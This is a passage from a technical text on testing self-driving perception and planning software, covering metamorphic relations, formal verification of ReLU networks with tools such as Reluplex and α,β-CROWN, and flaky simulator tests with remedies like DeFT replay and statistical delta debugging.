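where ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. Nobody has to know the correct angle. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that work this way. DeepTest applies geometric changes and other transformations to camera images and checks the steering angle, using neuron coverage to guide its choices. DeepRoad uses a generative network to redraw a road scene in rain or snow, and it exposed errors of a kind that earlier tests had not. The darkened image that sent DAVE-2 towards the guard rail violates a relation of this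 type too.

A relation could also have exposed the red-truck error. The colour of a truck should not affect whether a car brakes, so a tester could repaint the truck blue in the simulator and run the scene again. If the probability fell from 0.2 to nearly zero, the tester would know that something was wrong without labelling either frame. But the tester would have to think of changing the colour. A relation that changed only the weather would probably miss the error, because the truck would still be red.

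A metamorphic relation cannot detect a mistake that a network makes consistently, because it compares the network only with itself. A network that misses the same pedestrian in sunshine and in rain satisfies the weather relation. DeepXplore's comparison between networks can also miss mistakes, because several networks may make the same one, particularly if they learned from similar images.

The relations hold only roughly. Snow does not move the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same, but the car should brake earlier. If thick fog completely hides a pedestrian, a different output is correct. A small tolerance ε causes false alarms, while a large one lets real errors pass. When the rain is artificial, the network may also be reacting to a flaw in the generated image that no camera would produce.

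When a relation fails, at least one of the two outputs is usually wrong, but the test does not show which. It also does not point to any code, because the network ran the same lines for both images and only the numbers differed.

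## Why the network's decision boundary is hard to read or check

A program that makes a yes-or-no decision divides its possible inputs into two sets, and the border between them is its decision boundary. In the handwritten part of LAV's braking code, the boundary is a single number, 0.1. Any probability above it brakes the car, and an engineer can read the number, question it and change it. For the red truck, the boundary that matters separates images that make `brake_model` return more than 0.1 from images that do not. No line of code describes this boundary, and the network's weights determine it only through the whole calculation.

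An invented network with two inputs, x and y, and three hidden units is small enough to work out by hand. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. Engineers call this function, max(0, z), a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and it is very common in image networks. The units and the output are:

A = max(0, x − 1)

B = max(0, y − 1)

C = max(0, x + y − 3)

output = A + B − C − 0.5

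The car brakes if the output is above zero. When x = 1 and y = 2, the values are A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0. The output is then 0.5, so the car brakes.

A unit is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Once it is clear which units are on, the max functions drop out and the output is an ordinary linear formula:

| A | B | C | Where this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 | −0.5 |
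| on | off | off | x > 1, y ≤ 1, x + y ≤ 3 | x − 1.5 |
| off | on | off | x ≤ 1, y > 1, x + y ≤ 3 | y − 1.5 |
| on | on | off | x > 1, y > 1, x + y ≤ 3 | x + y − 2.5 |
| on | off | on | x > 1, y ≤ 1, x + y > 3 | 1.5 − y |
| off | on | on | x ≤ 1, y > 1, x + y > 3 | 1.5 − x |
| on | on | on | x > 1, y > 1, x + y > 3 | 0.5 |

The output crosses zero in only three of these regions, so the boundary consists of three straight pieces. A programmer could have written the same rule in one line: brake if x > 1.5, or y > 1.5, or x + y > 2.5. But neither 1.5 nor 2.5 appears in the network's definition. It is also hard to see what a change to the network would do. If the output subtracted 2C instead of C, the car would no longer brake when x and y are both 2, because the output there would fall from 0.5 to −0.5, but someone reading the definition would have no reason to suspect the 2. With three units,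 anyone can find the problem by redoing the table, but an image network has far too many units for that.

### Every unit is a branch

An engineer learns little about a network from code coverage because every input runs the same operations. The network still branches inside its max functions. Since max(0, z) returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, a symbolic executor has to follow both cases at every unit. The function `middle` had six paths, and this network has seven. Its three units have eight on/off patterns, but one cannot occur here because the sum of x and y cannot exceed 3 if neither exceeds 1.

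A layer of n units has 2ⁿ patterns, but how many can occur depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer unit divides the plane along a straight line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, which is 7 for three units and 5,051 for a hundred. With at least as many inputs as units, all 2ⁿ patterns can occur, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred units. Images have thousands of inputs, and each later layer can divide the pieces again.

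A general-purpose solver that treats every ReLU as an either-or choice may have to split a problem with n ReLUs into 2ⁿ smaller ones, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex*. They and other researchers also saw this growth in practice. Before *Reluplex*, even tools built specifically for neural networks had handled only very small ones, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

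Symbolic executors limit path explosion in ordinary programs by using actual runs as a guide, and this also works to a limited extent on a network. One run fixes which units are on and which are off. The network is a linear formula for all inputs that share this pattern, so a solver can quickly check whether the decision boundary crosses that region. But there may be an astronomical number of other regions. The paths also mean less than they do in handwritten code, where a path usually corresponds to a case the programmer had in mind, such as "y is no greater than x". A path through a network is a combination of on and off units that nobody chose to represent a case.

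### How close the boundary can lie

Adversarial examples, the images with small calculated changes that researchers used to test neuron coverage, are evidence that the boundary often passes close to ordinary images. This is partly because the network has so many inputs. Suppose a driving frame has 921,600 values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), and each value has a weight of 0.0001 in the network's score. Changing one value by one level out of 255 has almost no effect on the score. Nobody would notice if every value changed by one level, but if each change is in the direction that raises the score, together they add 921,600 × 0.0001 ÷ 255, or about 0.36.

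In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for three traffic-sign networks that classify between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. The 45 test cases used three images per network and let every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. In 36 cases, the best tool found a changed image that the network misclassified, and 34 of those searches took less than six seconds. No tool could prove any of the other nine cases safe. These networks store most of their weights as plus or minus one to save memory, so they may be more fragile than most.

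A program searched for these images on purpose, so the results do not show how often a car will meet one in ordinary driving.

### Solving the problem exactly

An engineer may not need to read the boundary if formal verification can prove that the boundary is not near a particular input. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a requirement on the output. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the output meets the requirement for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample.

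In the small network, the set could be every point within 0.4 of (1, 2) in each direction, so x runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and y from 1.6 to 2.4. The output must stay above zero across the whole set so that the car brakes. Testing cannot prove this because the set contains infinitely many points.

Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, looks for a counterexample by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear constraints. It gives each unit two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out. Everything in the network is then linear except the link between each unit's two variables. Reluplex lets variables violate these links temporarily, so it might hold a sum of −0.3 going into A and a value of 0.2 coming out. It picks a violated link or a variable outside its limits, corrects it, and repeats, since one correction may upset another. Occasionally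 it has to split on a unit, which means assuming that the unit is on, working through the consequences, and going back to try "off" if they lead to a contradiction. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which deals with convolutional networks (the usual kind for images), notes that some splits may be necessary to guarantee that the procedure ends, but that many problems need none. Reluplex usually avoids working through 2ⁿ cases because it splits only when it has to.

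Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. The inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and the output advises whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. Engineers could write these requirements down because each input, unlike a pixel, is a named physical quantity.

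Katz and colleagues also state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. One of these, a classic NP-complete problem, is deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses such as "p or q or r" has a solution. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, 1 − p − q − r) gives 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise, so one ReLU can check one clause. A network with a unit for each clause, and a few more to force the inputs to be 0 or 1, can check a whole formula. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether some input satisfies every clause could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution.

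This is a worst-case result, however. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built this way from random formulas of up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### Bounding the output

The fastest verifiers now work with bounds. The simplest kind pushes a range of values through the network, layer by layer. For the set around (1, 2), the calculation goes like this:

- x − 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so A lies between 0 and 0.4.
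- y − 1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and so does B.
- x + y − 3 lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so C lies between 0 and 0.8.
- The output is at least 0 + 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.7.

A lower bound above zero would have been a proof, but a bound of −0.7 does not show whether the real minimum is above zero. The real minimum is 0.1. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest B, which occurs at y = 1.6, with the largest C, which occurs at y = 2.4.

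Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build on a method called CROWN that avoids much of this waste by passing formulas through the network instead of ranges. B is on everywhere in the set, so the verifier can write it exactly as y − 1. A and C are "unstable", meaning that they are on for some inputs in the set and off for others. The verifier replaces each of them with a straight line that is safely too low or too high. C never exceeds ½(x + y − 2.2), the line that joins its values at the two ends of its range. A is never less than α(x − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1, and ½ turns out to be the best choice here. Then

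output ≥ ½(x − 1) + (y − 1) − ½(x + y − 2.2) − 0.5 = ½y − 0.9.

The terms in x cancel. Since y is at least 1.6, the output is at least −0.1. This bound is much closer to the truth but is still not a proof.

The verifier therefore uses a procedure called branch and bound. It picks an unstable unit, here C, and bounds the output separately for C off and C on. If C is off, the output is A + y − 1.5, which is at least 0.1 because A cannot be negative. If C is on, the output is A + 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5 because A is never less than x − 1. Both bounds are above zero, so the proof needs only two cases instead of eight. If either bound had been below zero, the verifier would have split that case again on another unit. If the engineer had asked for a distance of 0.6 instead of 0.4, no proof would have been possible, because the output is −0.1 at x = 1 and y = 1.4. The verifier would then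 have had to find a counterexample like this one.

Splitting also gives the verifier extra information. When C is off, x + y cannot exceed 3. Earlier versions of bound propagation could not use such a condition, and the solvers that could were slow. Wang and colleagues add the condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, β, and improve the bound by adjusting β and α in small steps. Their method runs well on graphics processors, and on a common set of test problems it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with those solvers. Their tool, α,β-CROWN, won the competition in 2021, and its current version won again in 2026.

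Abstract interpretation is a long-established kind of static analysis that computes the possible range of a variable without running the program. The developers of PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, describe their tool as using this method. So program analysis does work on neural networks, and the remark in ROCAS about deep learning and traditional program analysis is too broad if it means otherwise. But verification is narrower than debugging. A verifier can establish that a network misbehaves somewhere in a set of inputs and supply an example, but it does not locate a fault in the weights.

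### What verifiers can prove in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular sets of test problems. A year later, the competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets. Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

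These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN in 2026:

| Network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 weights | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million weights | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 weights | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
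| Reduced YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The original ACAS Xu proofs in 2017 took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools have since settled all 186 cases within a limit of just under two minutes per case, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

VGG-16, a standard image classifier from the 2010s, is a much larger network, with 138 million weights. Its test cases ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Fifteen of the 18 proofs took between 9 and 27 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. Yet the same tool fails on many transformers with 70,000 weights. The number of weights matters less than the number of units that are unstable over the chosen set of inputs, because only those units require splitting. If the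 set is small enough, almost every unit stays on or stays off, and even a huge network behaves nearly like a linear formula. Transformers also contain functions that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is.

Object detection is closer to what a car needs. YOLO detectors draw boxes around objects and label them. For the competition, the α,β-CROWN team replaced most of a YOLO detector with a much smaller network and gave it images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases, taking two to seven seconds for each, but a driving frame has more than a hundred times as many input values. The requirement is also fairly weak. It holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence, even if the detector also reports a vehicle that isn't there. It therefore doesn't rule out errors like the red truck, where the network responds to something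 absent.

Full-size detectors remain difficult to verify. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar-image detectors, judged verifying real-world networks such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources. The VGG-16 results show that size alone no longer rules out a proof. Still, the competition's largest listed input has 1.2 million values, roughly the size of a camera frame, and all six of its test cases ended in counterexamples. These are useful to a tester, but they don't show whether the tools could prove anything about an input of that size.

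Developers can make proofs easier by training a network for that purpose, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When trained to withstand changes of 2 levels out of 255, the standard version of the network classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for 66%. With training for changes of 8 levels, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. Even with such networks and almost 17 minutes per case, the tool ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 cases.

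Verifiers can also be wrong. The rules award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools gave incorrect results, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in about a second each, while the runner-up managed 123. This may be a real advance, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the organisers of this test set had already removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

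A subtler problem is that many verifiers use exact real arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds the result of each operation, and different software may round differently or add in a different order. An input extremely close to the boundary can therefore fall on one side in the verifier and on the other in the running network. The 2026 rules make verdicts repeatable by fixing one version of the software for checking counterexamples, but this does not guarantee that the verdicts hold on every computer that might run the network.

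### What a proof covers

A typical proof shows that the network gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a known one. If the network is wrong about the known image, the proof shows only that it is also wrong about the images nearby.

The distance is nearly always a limit on how far each pixel value may change, often between 1 and 8 levels out of 255. An enormous number of images fall within this limit, but most are the original with faint noise that no camera would produce, and ordinary changes are left out. If a dark truck moves sideways by one pixel against a bright sky, the pixels along its edge may change by a hundred levels or more. A proof for the first image does not cover the second, although a person would struggle to tell them apart. Proofs around every image in LAV's training data would not have covered the red truck either, unless the data already contained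 a nearly identical picture of it.

Some researchers define the set by physical changes instead. In the competition's MetaRoom test cases, a camera moves in a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 36 km/h moves half a metre from one LAV camera frame to the next, which is 50,000 times the 0.01 mm movement. Work on larger changes of viewpoint continues, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) concerns the distortion of a flat surface seen from a different position.

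Another approach is to attach a second network that generates the images. In one set of test cases, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a small picture of a vehicle that far ahead. A perception network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two networks as one and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance. This replaces thousands of pixel inputs with five inputs that each have some meaning. Of 21 cases, α,β-CROWN proved 8, found counterexamples for 12 and reached no result on one. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. If it never produces a vehicle in fog, or produces one badly, the proof does not extend to a real vehicle in fog. A counterexample may also result from an error in the generator.

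*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) lists further approaches for aircraft landing on runways and for vehicles following lanes. Some simplify the perception network, and others model how a camera forms an image of that kind of scene. It also points out that the competition's tools treat a network in isolation, while other research examines whether the whole vehicle stays safe. All of these methods still require someone to show that the model resembles what the camera will see. This may be possible for a runway, which has a known shape and markings, but a city street is much harder to describe. The competition does not measure how many images from real drives fall inside any of its sets.

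A verifier could still help engineers investigate an accident. Given the image of the red truck, an engineer could check whether `brake_model` also returns more than 0.1 for every image whose pixel values differ from it by at most a few levels. A proof would rule out faint camera noise as the reason for the stop, so the truck's appearance would be the more likely cause. A counterexample would show that the car would have driven on if the picture of the truck had been slightly different.

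## Why the same test gives different results

Engineers who rerun a driving test in a simulator often see the car crash in one run and drive safely in the next, even though a trained network should return the same output for the same image every time. A test is "flaky" if it can pass in one run and fail in another with nothing changed. Flaky tests undermine delta debugging and every other method that compares runs.

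Feng and colleagues attribute the differing results to noise in the physical world, but simulated runs differ too, so some of the variation must come from the software and the computer running it.

### From rounding to missed frames

A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) is 0. Near 10⁸, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart, so −10⁸ + 1 rounds to −10⁸.

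Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that a rounding error repeats exactly if the program, hardware, settings and order of operations stay the same. The order can change when a processor runs many operations at once. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a network's long sums among many threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. Some kernels, the routines that run on a GPU, always combine the partial sums in the same order. Others add each partial sum as soon as its thread finishes, and the threads may finish in a different order on the next run. Some software also times several kernels when it starts and keeps the fastest, so two runs may use different kernels.

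These differences usually affect only the last few digits of the output, so they change a yes-or-no decision only when a value is almost exactly at the threshold. They would not have changed LAV's decision to brake for the red truck, because the output was about twice the threshold.

Timing can have a much larger effect. How long a network takes to process an image depends partly on what else the computer is doing. Suppose a camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds and the network normally takes 45. If the network once takes 60, the next image arrives before the network has finished, and the system may skip an image to catch up. The network then computes the same function on a different image than it would have otherwise.

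The timing of messages between modules causes similar variation. In ROS and in Cyber RT, the framework Apollo now uses, each module runs at its own pace and works with the latest message it has received on each channel. If a message arrives a millisecond too late, the module uses the previous one.

The simulator is another source of variation. CARLA runs on a game engine, and game developers care more about speed and smooth pictures than about repeatable results. Chance and colleagues explain that an engine may update parts of the scene in parallel, in no guaranteed order. It may also take longer steps through simulated time when the computer is busy, which can change the outcome of a collision. Many simulators have a synchronous mode, in which the simulated world waits for the driving system at each step. This prevents missed frames, but the simulator itself may still behave differently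 from run to run.

### How a small difference grows

A driving system's actions affect its next sensor readings, so a difference in one step carries over into the next. Suppose two runs start with the car's position differing by a ten-millionth of a metre, and the gap grows by 10% at each step. At 20 steps a second, the gap reaches a metre in about eight and a half seconds. If the gap instead shrinks by 10% at each step, it soon vanishes.

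In driving, small differences between runs can shrink or grow. A controller that steers towards the middle of the lane keeps reducing small differences in position. Differences grow where the car or another road user has to choose between two actions, such as going before or after another vehicle.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe a CARLA test on a three-lane motorway in which a car to the right cuts in front of the car under test. In one run, the other car accelerates ahead before cutting in, and the collision is so severe that the tested car cannot continue. In another, the other car is still slightly behind when it cuts in, so の cars collide at a lower relative speed, and the tested car recovers and finishes the route. Ten runs of this test produced six different sets of violations. Osikowicz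 and colleagues suspect that the other car's path differed slightly at the start and that the difference then grew, but they did not trace it step by step.

### How often the verdict changes

Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA without any neural network. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed paths at a T-junction and repeated each of six scenarios 1,000 times, varying how busy other programs kept the computer. The standard deviation of a car's position never exceeded 3 cm when two cars passed without colliding, but it reached 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. Pedestrians on their own repeated their paths almost perfectly. When the processors were no more than 75% busy and data from after a collision were excluded, the deviation stayed below 1 cm in all six scenarios.

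In an earlier trial by the same team, the paths were practically identical in 997 of 1,000 runs but off by more than 10 cm in the other three. A tester who ran that scenario ten times would have had only a 3% chance of seeing a deviation that large.

These measurements date from 2021 and concern positions, not whether a driving system passes its test. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often the verdict changes between runs of the same test. They used two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, in five set-ups, and generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up except the slowest, Transfuser, which had 100. They ran every test ten times in synchronous mode, holding constant the random settings they could control. The table gives the percentage of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

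| Simulator and driver | Staying in lane | Distance to other cars | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| CARLA, Pylot (modules with several networks) | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one large network) | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 0.9 | – | – | – |

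CARLA's autopilot uses conventional control, not a deep neural network, but it was flakier than Pylot on three of the four requirements and about equally flaky on the fourth. The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, yet 67% of tests were flaky on lane-keeping with traffic and only 1% on an empty road. The two set-ups measured lane-keeping slightly differently, but the gap is so large that the surroundings probably explain most of it.

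Amini and colleagues also looked for variation in the networks inside Pylot and Transfuser and found none. They suspect that the results differ because of timing between the simulator and the driving system, and random noise that both simulators add to camera images, but they did not establish the causes.

They conclude that modular systems are less flaky than a single large network. They reason that a single network passes small changes in an image directly to the steering, while Pylot's conventional controller may correct them. This is plausible, but their evidence comes almost entirely from lane-keeping. In tests of distance to other cars, Pylot was flaky in 6.4% of tests and Transfuser, the single network, in 4%. With only 100 Transfuser tests, that difference may be due to chance.

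A test whose results vary is not necessarily broken. Two of the researchers watched all ten runs of each of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one test, where the streets disappeared beneath the car. The other 39 involved unstable control or ordinary differences, such as the car avoiding a cyclist in one run and hitting the cyclist in another. Discarding flaky tests would therefore discard real failures.

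Osikowicz and colleagues have studied CARLA twice, both times with TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), they ran each of 128 scenarios ten times, for about five minutes per run, and found that 31.3% of the scenarios were flaky. At one four-way junction, the car got through safely in one run, got stuck facing a red car in another, and hit the red car in a third. In a fourth, it got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

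Their longer study used a newer version of CARLA and 220 short routes, each with one hazard, and 96 of the routes (43.6%) were flaky. Both studies counted a test as flaky if the number of violations of any kind changed between runs. A test with one collision in the first run and two in the second therefore counts as flaky, although both runs fail. This partly explains why the figures are higher than most of the CARLA results in the table above.

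The longer study also recorded everything the network received and every command it returned, and looked for the first difference between two runs. The recordings differed in all 220 scenarios. In 217 of them, the difference first appeared in one of the first three sets of sensor readings, before any command differed. A command differed first in only one scenario. This is strong evidence that most of the variation in CARLA starts in the simulator.

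Osikowicz and colleagues report that the similarity between two CARLA runs falls below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. This figure overstates how much the runs differ, because it is the product of the similarities of all the readings and commands up to that point. There are 480 of these in 12 seconds, so the product falls to 10% even if a typical one is 99.5% similar. All 220 scenarios produced differing recordings, but 124 of them had the same violations in all ten runs.

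MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave much more consistent results. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, and in a separate comparison of recordings, 71 of 1,500 showed any difference. In nine of those 71, the small driving network's command differed before its sensor readings did, so the network may occasionally contribute to the differences. A driving simulator can therefore be close to deterministic even when a neural network is driving. The results may not carry over to TransFuser++, because the study used a different driver in MetaDrive, which also has no pedestrians.

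### A repeatable planner with changing inputs

Even a deterministic planning module can produce different results from the same test. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and found that both planners always return the same path for the same input. The developers of both systems confirmed this. But when the whole system runs in real time, nobody controls exactly when the planner runs or which messages it has received by then.

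In one Apollo scenario, the car drives around a stationary vehicle and approaches another car waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stops behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulls up alongside, turns left from a lane meant for going straight, and hits the waiting car. The outcomes differ because the planner makes different plans at nearly the same place and time.

Huai and colleagues used eight test generators to produce 6,158 Apollo scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision. They then ran each scenario nine more times. Each rerun reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 of the 658 (72%) recurred in all nine. An engineer who reran one of the other 187 scenarios once and saw no collision might wrongly dismiss the original crash as a glitch. The median distance between a rerun's plans and the corresponding original plans was 0.23 metres when the rerun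 crashed again and 17 metres when it did not.

The proposed remedy is to test the planner alone on the inputs it had when the car crashed. DeFT, short for "deterministic frame-based testing", reconstructs these inputs from a recording of the messages between modules:

1. For each plan in the recording, DeFT finds the message that triggered the planner. The planner must have collected its inputs between that message and the publication of the plan, and DeFT picks a random moment in this interval.
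2. It chooses the route, car position, traffic-light and prediction messages that the planner probably had at that moment. It favours the newest of each kind but sometimes picks an older one, since messages can arrive late. It never picks a message older than the one it used for the previous plan.
3. It runs the planner on these inputs in sequence and checks whether each new plan matches the recorded one.

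DeFT exactly reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 plans, or 97%, while rerunning the whole scenario reproduced about 1,100 on average. DeFT also recovered the faulty plan behind all 658 collisions in every attempt. It took 15 to 79 seconds on average to reproduce a failure, depending on the test generator, compared with 57 to 334 seconds for rerunning the scenario until the crash recurred. On Autoware, where the tests used fewer and simpler scenarios, the typical reconstructed plan was also identical to the original.

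An engineer can add logging to the planner and run the same crash repeatedly, which makes ordinary program analysis possible again. But a DeFT test counts as passed when the planner no longer produces the old faulty plan, so a new plan that causes a different collision would also pass. Once the planner chooses a different path, the remaining recorded messages no longer match what the car would have encountered.

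In principle, the same approach could work for a perception network, since unchanged software should give the same output each time it processes a recorded image. But the recording would be harder to make. The planner's messages are small, while Huai and colleagues warn that recording raw sensor data can slow the driving system, which would change the timing of the run being investigated.

### Retraining changes the mistakes

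Retraining a network changes its mistakes even if the design and data stay the same, because training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order.

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) compared identical training runs using six networks and three datasets. Accuracy differed between runs by up to 10.8 percentage points, even after they excluded weak networks. When they held the deliberate randomness fixed, parallel computation and rounding still caused differences of up to 2.9 points. For a single category of images, the difference reached 52.4 points. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, where overall accuracy hardly changed but accuracy on some parts of the data was much more sensitive. Those parts matter most for debugging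 because accidents often involve unusual scenes.

Inconsistent test results defeat bisection, a common way of finding the change that introduced a bug. If version 1 works and version 1,000 does not, a programmer tests version 500, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. The search needs only about ten tests, but it assumes that every version before the harmful change passes and every version after it fails.

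Suppose that three in ten training runs produce a network that wrongly brakes for the red truck, whichever version of the code and data the developers use. An engineer who trains one network per version will get a mix of passes and failures. Bisection will still end at one version, but the change made there did not cause the error. To judge a version properly, the engineer would have to train several networks from it. Training nine per version would give a 96% chance of seeing the error at least once, but testing ten versions would then take 90 training runs.

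Developers can avoid retraining if they have kept the weights from each release. They can then use bisection to find a release where the error appeared, provided the error did not come and go between releases. They still cannot tell from bisection whether the error came from a change to the code or data, or from chance variation in that training run.

Fixing every random choice makes each version repeatable, but even a small change, such as adding one image to the training data, can alter the order of the examples and every weight update that follows. The engineer would get the same two networks each time, but would still not know whether the new image mattered or whether any other change would have had the same effect.

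### Forcing runs to repeat

Engineers can try to remove the variation by fixing the random seeds, using synchronous mode, keeping the simulated time step constant and choosing GPU kernels that add in a fixed order. They can also run everything on one processor core. Chance and colleagues mention rr, a debugger that does this so that threads cannot interfere with each other, though it loses the speed of parallel work.

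Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic GPU software increased training time by up to 746% on one type of GPU and up to 196% on another. These figures do not measure how much it would slow a network during driving. Making a complete driving system deterministic is also laborious. Huai and colleagues describe an earlier project that had to modify the driving software heavily to make individual modules run deterministically.

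A setting labelled "deterministic" may not make results repeatable. Chance and colleagues tried several such options in the game engine that CARLA runs on, and none reduced the variation significantly. Bugs can also cause variation even when the settings are correct. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a known fault in how CARLA 0.9.15 detects collisions, which may explain some of the variation in collision counts in their longer study.

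Timing varies in a real car, but a deterministic test shows only one of the possible outcomes. In Apollo's red-light scenario, a fixed schedule might always produce the safe stop and never the collision that otherwise happens in one run out of five. Deterministic execution is therefore more useful for studying a recorded failure than for finding new ones.

### Running the test many times

Engineers who accept the variation have to repeat their tests. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure, an engineer needs nine runs if p is 0.3 and 59 if p is 0.05.

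The same arithmetic applies to testing a suspected cause. If a car crashes in 30% of runs and an engineer then removes another vehicle from the scene, one safe run is weak evidence that the vehicle mattered, because 70% of runs were safe anyway. Nine safe runs in a row would happen only 4% of the time if the other vehicle had made no difference. Methods that compare two recordings likewise require a measurement of how much two unaltered runs differ.

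In delta debugging, these errors accumulate. Suppose the search tests a dozen shortened inputs, each of which still causes the failure in 30% of runs. Even with nine runs per input, there is a 39% chance that at least one input never triggers the failure, so the search wrongly rejects it.

Repeating tests also finds more failures. In an experiment by Amini and colleagues, running each random Pylot test ten times instead of once increased the number of cases found in which the car came too close to another vehicle from 19 to 66. To save time, the researchers trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's measurements would vary noticeably. For Pylot, the best classifier found 76% of such tests, and 92% of those it flagged did vary. An engineer could then repeat only the flagged tests, but would need to train a new classifier for each combination of simulator and driving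 system.

A test can also be repeated across simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran lane-keeping systems in more than one simulator at once and favoured roads on which the car failed in all of them. On average, 70% of the failures they found did not depend on a particular simulator, compared with 47% when they searched with only one. Comparing simulators helps separate faults in the driving system from quirks of a simulator, but it doesn't show how often a failure recurs within one simulator, and it may reject a real failure that only the most realistic simulator reproduces.

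### Delta debugging with statistics

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts delta debugging to tests that fail only some of the time, and evaluates three versions on two systems.

The first system, from the manufacturer Orona, assigns lifts to passengers. Its simulator is deterministic, but its results vary because the assignment program uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices. The second is a small rover that follows a track in the Gazebo simulator. A neural network turns its camera images into a speed and a rate of turn. Its results vary because of the simulator, the time needed to process each image, and delays in ROS messages.

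The basic version shortens a failing test as follows:

1. It runs the original test repeatedly and groups similar failures, since the rover might leave the track at one bend in some runs and at another bend in others. It keeps the most common group.
2. It cuts off everything after the failure.
3. It removes the first half of what remains and runs the shortened test 30 times.
4. If the same failure still occurs often enough, it removes half of the remainder. If not, it puts back half of what it last removed. It continues with smaller and smaller pieces until it reaches a single passenger or point on the track.

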